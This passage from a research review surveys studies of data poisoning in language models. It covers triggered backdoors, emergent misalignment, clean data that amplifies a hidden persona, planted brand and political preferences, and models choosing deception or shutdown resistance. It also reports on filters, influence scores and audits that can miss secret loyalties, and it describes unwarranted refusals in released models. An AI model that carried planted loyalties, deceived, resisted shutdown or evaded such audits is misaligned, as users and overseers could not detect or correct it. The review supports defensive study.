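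An earlier case, first reported in February 2025, used less innocent data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. The model then gave harmful or unethical answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, up from none before the training. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

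There is little to gain from making a chatbot behave as if it were 1838, but the bird-name study also used lists of German cities and Israeli dishes. Ye and colleagues mention a pro-Israel slant among its results, presumably from the list of dishes, which contains no opinion for a reviewer to object to.

A dataset of only bird names would still look odd to a buyer. Ye and colleagues therefore ran an automated search for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but shift a model towards one of eight behaviours. They found 6,575. Of those that produced a 19th-century persona, 85 percent also did so in all five other models the team tried, which had between 1 and 14 billion weights. The bird-name result is therefore not an isolated case. But the search counted any dataset that raised the behaviour detectably above the model's usual rate, and the increases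 were often modest. Some datasets also failed to reproduce the effect when the team repeated the training.

Putting data in a model's prompt doesn't reliably reproduce the effect of training on it. According to *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, some sets of facts made large open models adopt a persona, such as that of a US president, when the facts were only in the prompt, but the bird names, cities and dishes did not. This may be partly because of the models tested, since training on the bird names also has a much weaker effect on open models. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

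### Clean data that brought out the persona

Clarke and colleagues got the persona to appear in Qwen3-8B by adding harmless data. They put the name Michael in front of every request for an outdated bird name, which made "Michael" a potential trigger. In the clean examples, the same requests had the name James or Alice in front, and the answers were names from Audubon's book that are still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". After training, the team asked the model ten general questions, with and without a name in front, and used an AI judge to check whether each answer showed the persona.

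With 600 altered examples alone, at most 10 percent of the answers to Michael showed the effect. Adding as many as 1,000 clean examples made no difference. With 20,000 clean examples, the rate rose to 71.9 percent in Qwen3-8B and 77.3 percent in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google. For James and Alice, it stayed at about 6 percent or lower. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

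More clean data also meant more training steps, which might have caused the rise. To check, the team trained Gemma for the same number of steps on the same total number of examples, but altered only 100 of them. The rate was 7.7 percent, so longer training on mostly clean data does not produce the persona by itself.

The high rates are overstated because the judge was lenient. One of the researchers reread 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5 percent. Most of the others contained scattered old-fashioned fragments. A stricter reader accepted 27.5 percent of a sample of 40. Those answers came from smaller training runs, but if the same proportions held for the largest one, its rate would fall from 77.3 percent to about 43 percent, or 21 percent by the stricter standard. Even the lowest figure is well above the rate for other names,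 and the fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of clean data. When trained on 5,000 examples, 200 of them altered, Gemma showed the persona in 74 percent of answers if the clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds, and in 32 percent if they gave other names from Audubon's book. Qwen3-8B showed it in at most 0.5 percent of answers when the clean data was general questions and answers.

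### German learned from lists of numbers

The same thing happened when Clarke and colleagues adapted the number-list experiment on owls. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists for a user called Michael. The original model, without that instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. The team then trained other copies of the model on the lists and asked them everyday questions in English.

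| Training data | Answers to Michael in German |
|---|---|
| 5,000 altered lists | 0% |
| The same lists, with as many training steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 altered lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 altered and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |
| 10,000 altered lists and 20,000 general questions and answers | 0% |

The student trained on the large mixture answered everyone else in English. Neither more training nor twenty times as much altered data had nearly as large an effect as the clean lists (second and third rows), which rules out the simplest objections. In Gemma, clean lists raised the rate from 0 to 98.7 percent.

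Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was altered. With no altered lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. The rate rose to 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were altered, then fell to 0 when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7 percent with 30 percent of the lists altered, and it peaked with 35 percent altered. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the height or position of the peak. Bird names followed the same pattern, but the rates were highest when 2 to 15 percent of the examples were altered.

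A preference for owls showed a similar pattern. After the student trained on 10,000 lists from a teacher that preferred owls, its own preference for owls rose only 0.4 percentage points more for Michael than for other names. Adding 100,000 clean lists raised the difference to about 50 points.

The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". They then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training. It classified 9.8 percent of them as 7s. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, keeping the number of training steps the same, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. Adding correctly labelled images of the other digits instead lowered the figure to 6.2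 percent.

In *Phantom Transfer*, clean answers weakened the hidden preference, probably because the altered answers had no trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their number lists, German disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried, including some where its rate had exceeded 90 percent.

### A regression with two causes

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every altered example has two features, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael), and the student has to work out which one goes with German. Suppose the task has a strength of 3 inside the model and the name a strength of 1, because a whole task leaves a bigger mark than one word. Let *u* and *v* be the weights that the student gives them. To reproduce the full trait on the altered examples, it needs

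3*u* + *v* = 1

Many pairs of weights would do. Training tends to prefer small changes, so take the pair with the smallest *u*² + *v*²:

| Solution | *u* | *v* | *u*² + *v*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.333 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Trigger only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

In the smallest solution, the task accounts for 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the trait and the name for 0.1. An everyday question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so it brings out only a tenth of the trait, which may be too little to change the language of the answer.

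Clean lists contain the task without the name, and their writer had no German instruction. They add a second condition:

3*u* = 0

Now *u* must be 0 and *v* must be 1, so the name accounts for the whole trait, and everyday questions from Michael produce the full trait. The altered examples are the same as before, but the task can no longer explain them.

The published model is a little more general, because it lets the student fit the data imperfectly in exchange for smaller weights. The share of the trait that the trigger carries is

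*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*𝒸))

where *n*ₚ is the number of altered examples, *n*𝒸 is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists giving weight to the task and to the trigger. With strengths of 3 and 1, *c* is nine times *a*. Without clean data, the last term is therefore 9, and if the resistance is very weak the middle term vanishes, which gives *L* = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With matched clean data the last term vanishes too, and *L* = 1. The hand calculation is thus the published model with the resistance set close to zero.

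To draw their curves, Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. For 5,000 altered lists alone, this gives

*L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

and with 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists

*L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

These numbers are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but that proves little because the team picked the constants for illustration, and *L* is the strength of a tendency, not a percentage of German answers. The shape of the formula is more informative. The term 0.3 depends only on the number of altered examples, so clean data can never push *L* above 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Fewer altered examples lower this ceiling, which fits the finding that a few hundred are not enough.

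Measurements inside two of the students are consistent with this explanation. At one late layer, the instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations by 736 units. In the student trained only on altered lists, activations had moved 100 units in that direction for Michael and 51 for other names, a slight shift towards German that never appeared in its answers. In the student trained on the mixture, they had moved 600 units for Michael and only about 30 for the others. The regression predicts this pattern if the first student linked German mainly to the task and the second to the name, although one student of each kind is a small sample.

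The regression model also fails to match other results. It predicts that if the clean lists matched the altered ones perfectly, the effect in the fixed-size experiment would peak when half the lists were altered, but the peak came at 30 or 35 percent. It also implies that altered data alone should never work, but Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 altered lists with no clean data, and did so every time with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

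### What a test of one dataset can miss

Suppose a buyer receives the 5,000 altered lists and, as a precaution, trains a trial copy of Qwen3-8B on them alone. This copy would answer in English even if someone asked it a question as Michael. The buyer approves the lists and adds them to 100,000 similar lists from other sources, and the finished model answers Michael in German. The trial was competent, but the altered lists have this effect only in combination with the other data, so the buyer would have had to test them in its own mixture to detect it.

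A buyer could well have suitable clean data already, since developers often collect many examples of the same kind of task. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the feature that sets one batch apart could be a template only one source uses, or a subject area, rather than a name. They point to developers who train one student model on the answers of several specialist teacher models, as DeepSeek does. If the teacher for one subject had an unintended trait, the other teachers' answers could serve as the clean data, and the student might show the trait only when asked about that subject. This could happen without anyone planning it, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

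Clean data can also hide a behaviour that altered data teaches on its own, and there is evidence of this in larger models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with ordinary helpful answers mixed in. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions, but the rates of harmful answers were 22.3 and 31.2 percent, respectively, when a system prompt asked for a format that resembled the code. Further training on 10,000 helpful answers did not remove the problem. The clean data here restricted the behaviour to certain prompts, whereas in homeopathic learning it brings the behaviour out. In both cases, a tester who doesn't know the cue sees a normal model.

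Released models also refuse, write code or show other behaviours in situations that do not call for them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used an automated search to find such behaviours in all seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Dubiński and colleagues attribute them to differences in format and style between parts of the training data. This makes it more plausible that large models tie behaviour to incidental features, though it does not show that clean data can strengthen an altered dataset's effect on them.

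Clean examples that share the trigger weaken the effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports an experiment in which a fixed instruction accompanied examples of an unwanted trait. When the researchers replaced some of those examples with clean replies under the same instruction, the trait became weaker under that instruction in every set-up. Similarly, in the regression, if half the lists for Michael came from a teacher without the German instruction, the name would account for half the trait instead of all of it. A model would therefore be harder to steer through that name if its buyer already had plenty of varied data from users called Michael, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot set out to collect such data.

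### Where the effect stops

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated homeopathic learning in two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, using purpose-built data. They have not tested it in pretraining or in the full training of a large model. Nearly all their runs used LoRA add-ons. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, it learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs, but in six of them it later stopped doing so completely. A long commercial training run might also make such a behavior disappear.

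The effect also needs enough altered examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 altered ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B. It answered Michael in German 18 percent of the time after 500, and 70 percent after 1,500. The minimum seems to depend on how many altered examples each training step includes, so a buyer could not use a fixed number as a safety limit. With only 500 altered lists, adding more clean ones eventually weakened the effect again.

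The need for closely matched clean data is probably the hardest condition for a supplier to meet. Replacing half of the clean number lists with general questions and answers cut the rate of German from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who had written the answers, and replacing all of them cut it to zero. A supplier that knows nothing about the rest of the training mixture might therefore achieve nothing. The trigger also limits what a supplier could gain, because the disposition reaches only users whose prompts contain the trigger. A bank would gain little from a model that favours it when the user is called Michael, but a model that favours it whenever a question is in a particular app's standard format could affect everyone who uses that app.

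## How much altered data is needed

Experiments have given different answers on whether the effect of altered data depends on the number of altered examples or their share of the training set, partly because they tried to plant different things in the model. If share is what matters, a developer can make 1,000 altered examples harmless by mixing them with enough other data, but if number is what matters, mixing doesn't help. A few hundred documents can train a model to react to a secret phrase almost regardless of the rest of its training data. When the aim is to plant a disposition, the amount of other text on the same subject and the training that follows seem to matter more.

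### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best evidence that the number of altered documents matters comes from an experiment with a trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, half of them on a standard amount of text for their size and the others on half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed the trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise, but no model learned to do this with 100.

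Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for the largest model. If the outcome had depended on the share of altered text, the largest model should have needed about twenty times as many documents.

The team found the same thing when it taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The result also held in fine-tuning, where Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many altered examples were needed.

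However, almost none of that extra data was relevant to the planted behaviour. No ordinary web page contains the trigger phrase, so the largest model learned no other response to it from the remaining 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). In the fine-tuning runs, the clean examples most similar to the altered ones were harmful requests that the model should refuse. The team always included equal numbers of these and the altered examples, however many ordinary requests it added.

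### Why a preference is different

It helps to count only the examples that bear on the behaviour in question. If *k* altered examples and *m* clean ones do, the altered part of the relevant data is

*r* = *k* / (*k* + *m*)

For a secret trigger, *m* is 0, so *r* is 1 however large the training set becomes. For a preference between two banks, *r* falls as the training set grows and includes more clean documents comparing them. Suppose 250 altered documents praise one bank and 1,000 clean ones compare the two fairly. Then *r* is 250/1,250, or 20 percent. In a training set ten times larger, with 10,000 fair comparisons and the same 250 altered documents, *r* is about 2 percent.

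This is only a rough guide, since a model does not simply average what it reads, and 100 documents failed even with *r* equal to 1. Producing gibberish is also unusually easy to learn, whereas a model that favours a government has to recognise hundreds of different situations where it could do so and respond differently in each. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

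*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the study in which later training weakened a planted preference, is the one fairly direct test. The researchers used no trigger. They added text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, then measured how often each model assigned the favoured answer a higher probability. They report the altered text as a share of the training data, but they trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight, so the amount can also be calculated. Models with very different shares turn out to have been trained on similar amounts of altered text.

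| Model size (weights) | Altered share | Altered tokens | Rise before fine-tuning | Rise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
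| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of altered data predicts the effect much better than its share of the dataset does. In the top and bottom pairs, a tenfold difference in share barely changed the effect. The middle pair fits less well, so share may have had some influence. These results are evidence against the idea that a large enough dataset will always dilute a preference, even if it does not dilute a trigger. One possible reason is that web pages rarely compare Citroën with Renault in the way the test did, which would keep *m* small. A preference about a much-discussed subject such as Taiwan might behave differently, but the study did not include one.

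The pattern did not hold after fine-tuning, and most of the effect disappeared in the larger models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a rise of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Evidence that share matters

An older experiment on human ratings reached the opposite conclusion from Souly and colleagues. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest rater who marks harmful answers as better whenever the request contains a trigger. Altering 0.5 percent of the ratings (212 of them) was enough to corrupt the reward model, which learns from the ratings how to score answers. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at preferring the safe answer fell from 75 to 44 percent. But the chatbot trained on those scores stayed safe until about 5 percent of the ratings were altered. The rater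 influences the chatbot only through the reward model's scores, which weakens the effect considerably.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the percentage of altered ratings matters more than the number. They base this on the finding that training the chatbot twice on data with 3 percent altered worked less well than training it once on data with 5 percent, even though the two passes included more altered requests in total. This is weak evidence because they never changed the size of the dataset, so the result could depend on either the 5 percent rate or the count of about 2,100 altered ratings. Training on the same request twice may also have less effect than training on two different ones. An experiment that kept 2,100 altered ratings and multiplied the honest ones would settle the question.

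*Phantom Transfer* provides better evidence, because the share of altered examples mattered more than their number in its experiments, and one half-and-half mixture of altered and clean data in the team's blog post had no effect. The clean answers responded to the same kind of everyday request as the altered ones, so they probably counted towards *m*.

Openly slanted answers keep more of their effect when mixed with neutral data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), 1,000 politically slanted examples still shifted a model's politics when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 or 52,000 neutral ones. In the larger mixture, the slanted examples made up less than 2 percent of the total. Training on slanted answers about one topic also shifted answers on other topics, more strongly in GPT-3.5 than in Llama 2.

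Two years later, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat used even less data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned left or right, and its views then leaned the same way on subjects far from economics. Mixing in generic data did not remove the effect. They saw similar shifts from datasets about music and from data resembling what a business might use, such as replies from a personnel department. Each answer could be defensible on its own, so this data is closer than gibberish to what a supplier could covertly provide.

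These results fit the idea of relevant share. Instructions about recipes or grammar contain no opposing views, so adding 52,000 of them increases the total but barely increases *m*. Repeating the experiments with balanced political answers as the clean data would be more informative.

### Text about how AI behaves

Most of these experiments planted one preference or reaction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change something broader, a model's readiness to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. Then they had each model choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one in thousands of short scenarios.

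Without added documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. When about 1 percent of the training text was added documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9 percent. The same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly raised it only to 51 percent. On a second set of scenarios, which none of the added documents were written to match, the documents about good behavior cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while those about bad behavior had no effect.

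So pretraining text can change broad dispositions, but the one percent used here came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Tice and colleagues didn't look for the smallest amount that would work, and they say it is an open question whether a fixed amount is enough for larger models.

A tenth as much good-behaviour text worked nearly as well when it was added in the last 1 percent of pretraining. After both models had gone through the same later training, the misaligned rate was 15.2 percent with the late text and 13.2 percent with text added throughout. But the late text made up half of the training data in that final stretch, compared with 1 percent when text was added throughout, so the total amount fell while the share rose. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the total or the share matters more, though it suggests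 that a supplier whose data arrives late needs less of it.

### One dataset, two buyers

A supplier could sell the same 20,000 examples to two buyers. One, a laboratory, might add them to 480,000 others, so they make up 4 percent of its fine-tuning data. The other, a small firm, might send them to a fine-tuning service as its entire training set.

| Rule | Laboratory (4%) | Small firm (100%) |
|---|---|---|
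| About 250 examples are enough for a simple trigger | Model learns the trigger | Model learns the trigger |
| About 5% of the data must be altered | Slightly too little | Far more than enough |
| A hidden preference needs more than half the data | No effect | Strong effect |
| The altered part of the relevant data decides | Depends on the other 480,000 | Strong effect |

The table's thresholds come from different settings (the 250 from pretraining, the 5 percent from ratings, and the "more than half" from one target in one student), so none of them is a safety limit. The first three rows are also based on the supplier altering all 20,000 examples. To plant a simple trigger, the supplier could alter only 250 of them, or 0.05 percent of the laboratory's data.

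For the last row, suppose that 1,000 of the supplier's examples discuss a certain government, all with a slight lean, and 2,000 of the laboratory's other examples discuss it fairly. The altered part of the relevant data is then a third, not 4 percent. For a subject that only 50 of the other examples mention, it is 95 percent. A laboratory that looked only at the supplier's 4 percent would therefore underestimate its influence on neglected subjects. (The laboratory's other data might even strengthen a triggered disposition, as closely matched clean lists did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.)

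The small firm is worse off under every rule except the first, which treats the two buyers alike. It may also train on its 20,000 examples several times. In one of Cho and colleagues' runs, Llama learned a gender stereotype from code, and its bias score rose from 13.1 to 20.6 as training continued, then levelled off. But in their main experiment, the average rise in bias from code was smaller after six passes than after three.

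But the firm's model reaches few people. If each user asks one relevant question, a 50-point shift in the firm's model changes about 250 answers for its 500 customers, while a one-point shift in a general model with 100 million users would change a million. These figures are also invented. Most of the experiments above could not reliably detect a one-point shift.

### What later training leaves behind

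The laboratory has another advantage over the firm, because it usually keeps training the model. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text after the German trigger had become almost perfectly reliable, the trigger slowly weakened. They tried three ways of mixing in the altered examples, and all three worked equally well at first, but the effects faded at different speeds. A planted behaviour's initial strength is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last. They did not test whether their triggers survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training.

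Tice and colleagues ran that kind of test for broad dispositions. They put all their models through the same later training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time, which is a large difference to remain after so much training.

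The effect of the harmful version did not last in the same way. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly. But harmful text added late in pretraining caused a lasting increase in misalignment. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each model, and their later training was simpler than a leading laboratory's, so these differences need to be replicated.

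It is unclear why this disposition lasted when the preference for Citroën mostly vanished. Tice and colleagues added at least a hundred times as much text as the brand experiment did, and that alone may explain the difference. Their safety data also dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and barely covered deception or seeking power. A disposition may persist if later training never addresses it.

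*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that models' preferences between countries take shape in the training that follows pretraining and are not simply inherited from web text. This is compatible with Waight and colleagues' finding that state media can shift a model, since both stages can contribute. If later training has the larger influence, a supplier of fine-tuning data is better placed to steer a model than someone who publishes web pages. The supplier also avoids most of the effort wasted on planting text in web pages. The brand researchers estimate that about 0.13 percent of web pages would both accept a planted comment and carry it through a developer's filters, so getting 250 altered pages into a training set would mean targeting around 190,000.

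The small firm does no more training after fine-tuning, so whatever the model learned from the 20,000 examples reaches customers unchanged.

### Models trained on an affected model

A bias that survives in the laboratory's model could spread further if that model writes training data for other models. The owl experiments and *Phantom Transfer* both show that a single transfer of this kind can work, and Cloud and colleagues got the effect from teacher models that had acquired their preference through fine-tuning.

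Dilution offers less protection if the laboratory's model then writes all the training data for a smaller one. The supplier's examples made up 4 percent of the laboratory's data, but every example the smaller model trains on comes from a teacher with whatever lean remains. That lean may be weak, and a weak lean might not pass on at all. If each student kept half of its teacher's lean, the third student would have an eighth of the original.

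Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence, in which a supplier's small share of altered data passes through a developer's full training and then through several generations of student models. Most existing experiments start with a teacher model that was deliberately given a strong preference. They show that students can inherit a preference, but not how much of it would remain if it had first been diluted and partly corrected.

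## How altered data and affected models can be detected

A buyer who suspects a dataset can check the examples, a model trained on them, or the supplier's records. Screening the examples takes few resources and can stop bad data before it reaches a model, but it has worked poorly on the best-disguised datasets.

### Screening single examples

Draganov and colleagues tried to filter altered answers out of their *Phantom Transfer* datasets, in which everyday answers carried a hidden preference. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other was an AI judge. The team also tested versions of the filters that had more information than any real buyer would have. In these versions, the word filter could compare the data with clean answers from the same teacher model, and the judge knew the method and the target. No filter flagged more than about 6 percent of the altered answers, and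 the filters flagged clean answers roughly as often.

On cruder attacks, the same two filters flagged every example that contained a nonsense trigger word. The informed judge also flagged every example in the dataset of Israeli dishes, which the word filter missed completely. A judge that knows what to look for can therefore recognise a slanted choice of subject, but it could not recognise a preference spread thinly over thousands of ordinary answers.

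A filter that flags altered and clean examples at the same rate is no better than picking examples at random, however many it flags. Suppose 10,000 of a million examples are altered and a filter flags 5 percent of both kinds. It flags 500 altered examples and 49,500 clean ones, so 1 percent of the flagged examples are altered, the same share as in the whole dataset. Deleting the flagged examples leaves 9,500 altered ones among 950,000, which is still 1 percent. Even if the filter caught half of the altered examples while still flagging 5 percent of the clean ones, it would flag about ten clean examples for each altered one.

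Filtering did little to protect the models. After the informed judge had filtered the pro-Reagan data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64 percent of its answers, compared with 80 percent when the team deleted a tenth of the data at random. Four outlier-detection methods also failed, but the test may have been unfair because such methods look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and here every example was altered.

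An AI judge may also look for the wrong thing. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained students on a biased teacher's paraphrases of ordinary sentences. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with it, and by 18.1 when they contradicted it. A judge searching for praise of dolphins would have passed both sets. (Teacher and student were the same model, so this may not hold for a supplier who uses a different one.)

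### Scoring what a dataset would teach

Instead of asking whether each example looks suspicious, a buyer can estimate what the whole dataset would teach. Cho and colleagues did this with the log-linear score, which measures how much more probable a given system prompt makes each example. They used a sentence stating a suspected stereotype as the system prompt and averaged the scores over the dataset. They then repeated this with 20 control sentences of the same form about neutral subjects, such as volcanoes, and calculated

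*z* = (*w* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *w* is the average score for the suspected stereotype, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the 20 control averages. They flagged any dataset with *z* above 3. With invented figures of 0.025 for *w*, 0.010 for *μ* and 0.004 for *σ*, *z* is 3.75 and the dataset fails.

This test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. Cho and colleagues suggest that the test works best on the biases that affect students most. Their results only partly support this, because the gender stereotype had the second-largest average effect on students.

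Twelve neutral datasets are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20 percent, 12 datasets would produce no false alarms about 7 percent of the time. The threshold should in theory keep the rate below 0.5 percent, but only when testing for one suspected bias. A buyer who tested a clean dataset for 100 unrelated biases, each with a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, would have a 39 percent chance of at least one.

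The results also depend on which model scores the data. Cho and colleagues had each model score data it had written, because a model from another family gave high scores to everything, including neutral data. A buyer who does not know which model wrote the data would struggle to choose a scoring model.

A supplier who knew about the test could delete the highest-scoring examples before delivery. That would probably remove much of the effect, since Shah and colleagues found that students trained on the lowest-scoring number lists barely acquired the teacher's preference.

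Persona vectors are a faster way to score training examples. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait, such as flattery. Researchers find it by comparing the model's average activations on answers that show the trait with those on answers that do not. They then measure how far each training example's activations point in that direction. This works on ordinary text but not on number lists, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

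To use either score, the buyer must first name a suspected target. Jürß and Liò avoid this by searching for the words closest to a dataset. When they had clean answers from the same teacher, the 20 closest words included one related to the true target in 97 percent of cases and one related to a given wrong target in 7 percent. When they did not know the teacher, these rates were 57 and 11 percent. The search returns 20 words for any dataset, so its results do not prove that anyone altered the data. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully altered datasets, but a supplier could mix altered answers with clean ones.

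### Finding unsuspected lessons in ratings

Concept analysis also works without a named suspicion, and researchers have tried it on a real public dataset. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied Dolci, an open collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. The analysis has four steps:

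1. Record which features are more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, and group similar examples.
3. Look for groups of examples where the preferred answers favour a concept unusually strongly.
4. Have another AI model describe those groups in words, and check the descriptions by reading examples.

The team then trained a model on Dolci and compared how it changed with the predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored 0.9 for general changes and 0.58 for changes limited to particular kinds of prompt. The analysis also found examples that rewarded answering unsafe requests, and models trained on Dolci became worse at refusing them. Another group of examples rewarded flattery, but only in answers about physics.

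A supplier's bias towards one bank would resemble the physics case, where the predictions were weaker. Such groups often made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5 percent of the examples, but they were testing ways of suppressing known traits, so that experiment doesn't show whether the analysis would have discovered them. Draganov and colleagues consider concept analysis promising but do not report trying it on their own datasets.

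### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

If a trained model shows a bias, the developer can look for its source in the training data using data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure the difference, but doing this for every example would take too much computation.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give a formula equivalent to

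*I* = *b*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*m*

Here *m* is the direction in which training on the example pushes the model's weights, *b* is how much the behaviour changes when each weight changes a little, and *H* accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data limits such changes. Suppose an example pushes two weights by 0.02 and −0.01, and the model's measured praise for a bank rises by 3 per unit increase in the first weight and by 1 per unit increase in the second. Leaving out *H*, the example's influence is 3 × 0.02 + 1 × (−0.01) = 0.05.

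Influence scores based on one test answer often pick training examples that merely share its wording. Kowal and colleagues therefore measured each example's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents the whole behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice, and then removed the highest-scoring examples. Models retrained on the remaining data gave answers that were much less malicious.

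Scoring 1,000 examples took nearly 20 minutes with influence functions and under a minute with a simple persona vector. At those speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions and about 16 hours with the persona vector.

These tests used fairly obvious material. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that rating how harmful each example looked also identified the examples that most affected the model. Such ratings would not help with innocuous-looking data, such as polite answers about camping. The researchers also found that scores calculated on one model were less useful for filtering another model's data.

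A high score does not prove causation either. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced harmful behaviour to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably produce the behaviour, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. A developer could still add up the scores for each supplier's examples to decide whose data to investigate first.

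### Questioning the model

Asking a model about its preferences is easy and sometimes reveals that it has been steered. Draganov and colleagues asked pro-Reagan models questions such as "What is your favourite thing?" and had an AI judge decide whether anything seemed wrong with the answers. The judge flagged 100 percent of these evaluations, compared with 30 percent for an unsteered control model.

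At those rates, if one of 100 models had been steered, an auditor who tested them all would flag it and about 30 others. The questions were also closely related to the planted preference, an advantage an auditor would not have when looking for an unknown preference.

Automated audits did worse. The team used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model questions another at length and a third scores the conversation. Petri's scores for the steered models were close to those for the control, perhaps because the scoring targets alarming behaviour, which does not include a fondness for Reagan. Direct questioning was also much less reliable when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Loyalties that depend on narrow conditions are even harder to find by questioning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports this result for auditors who did not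 know whom the model favoured.

### Comparing activity before and after training

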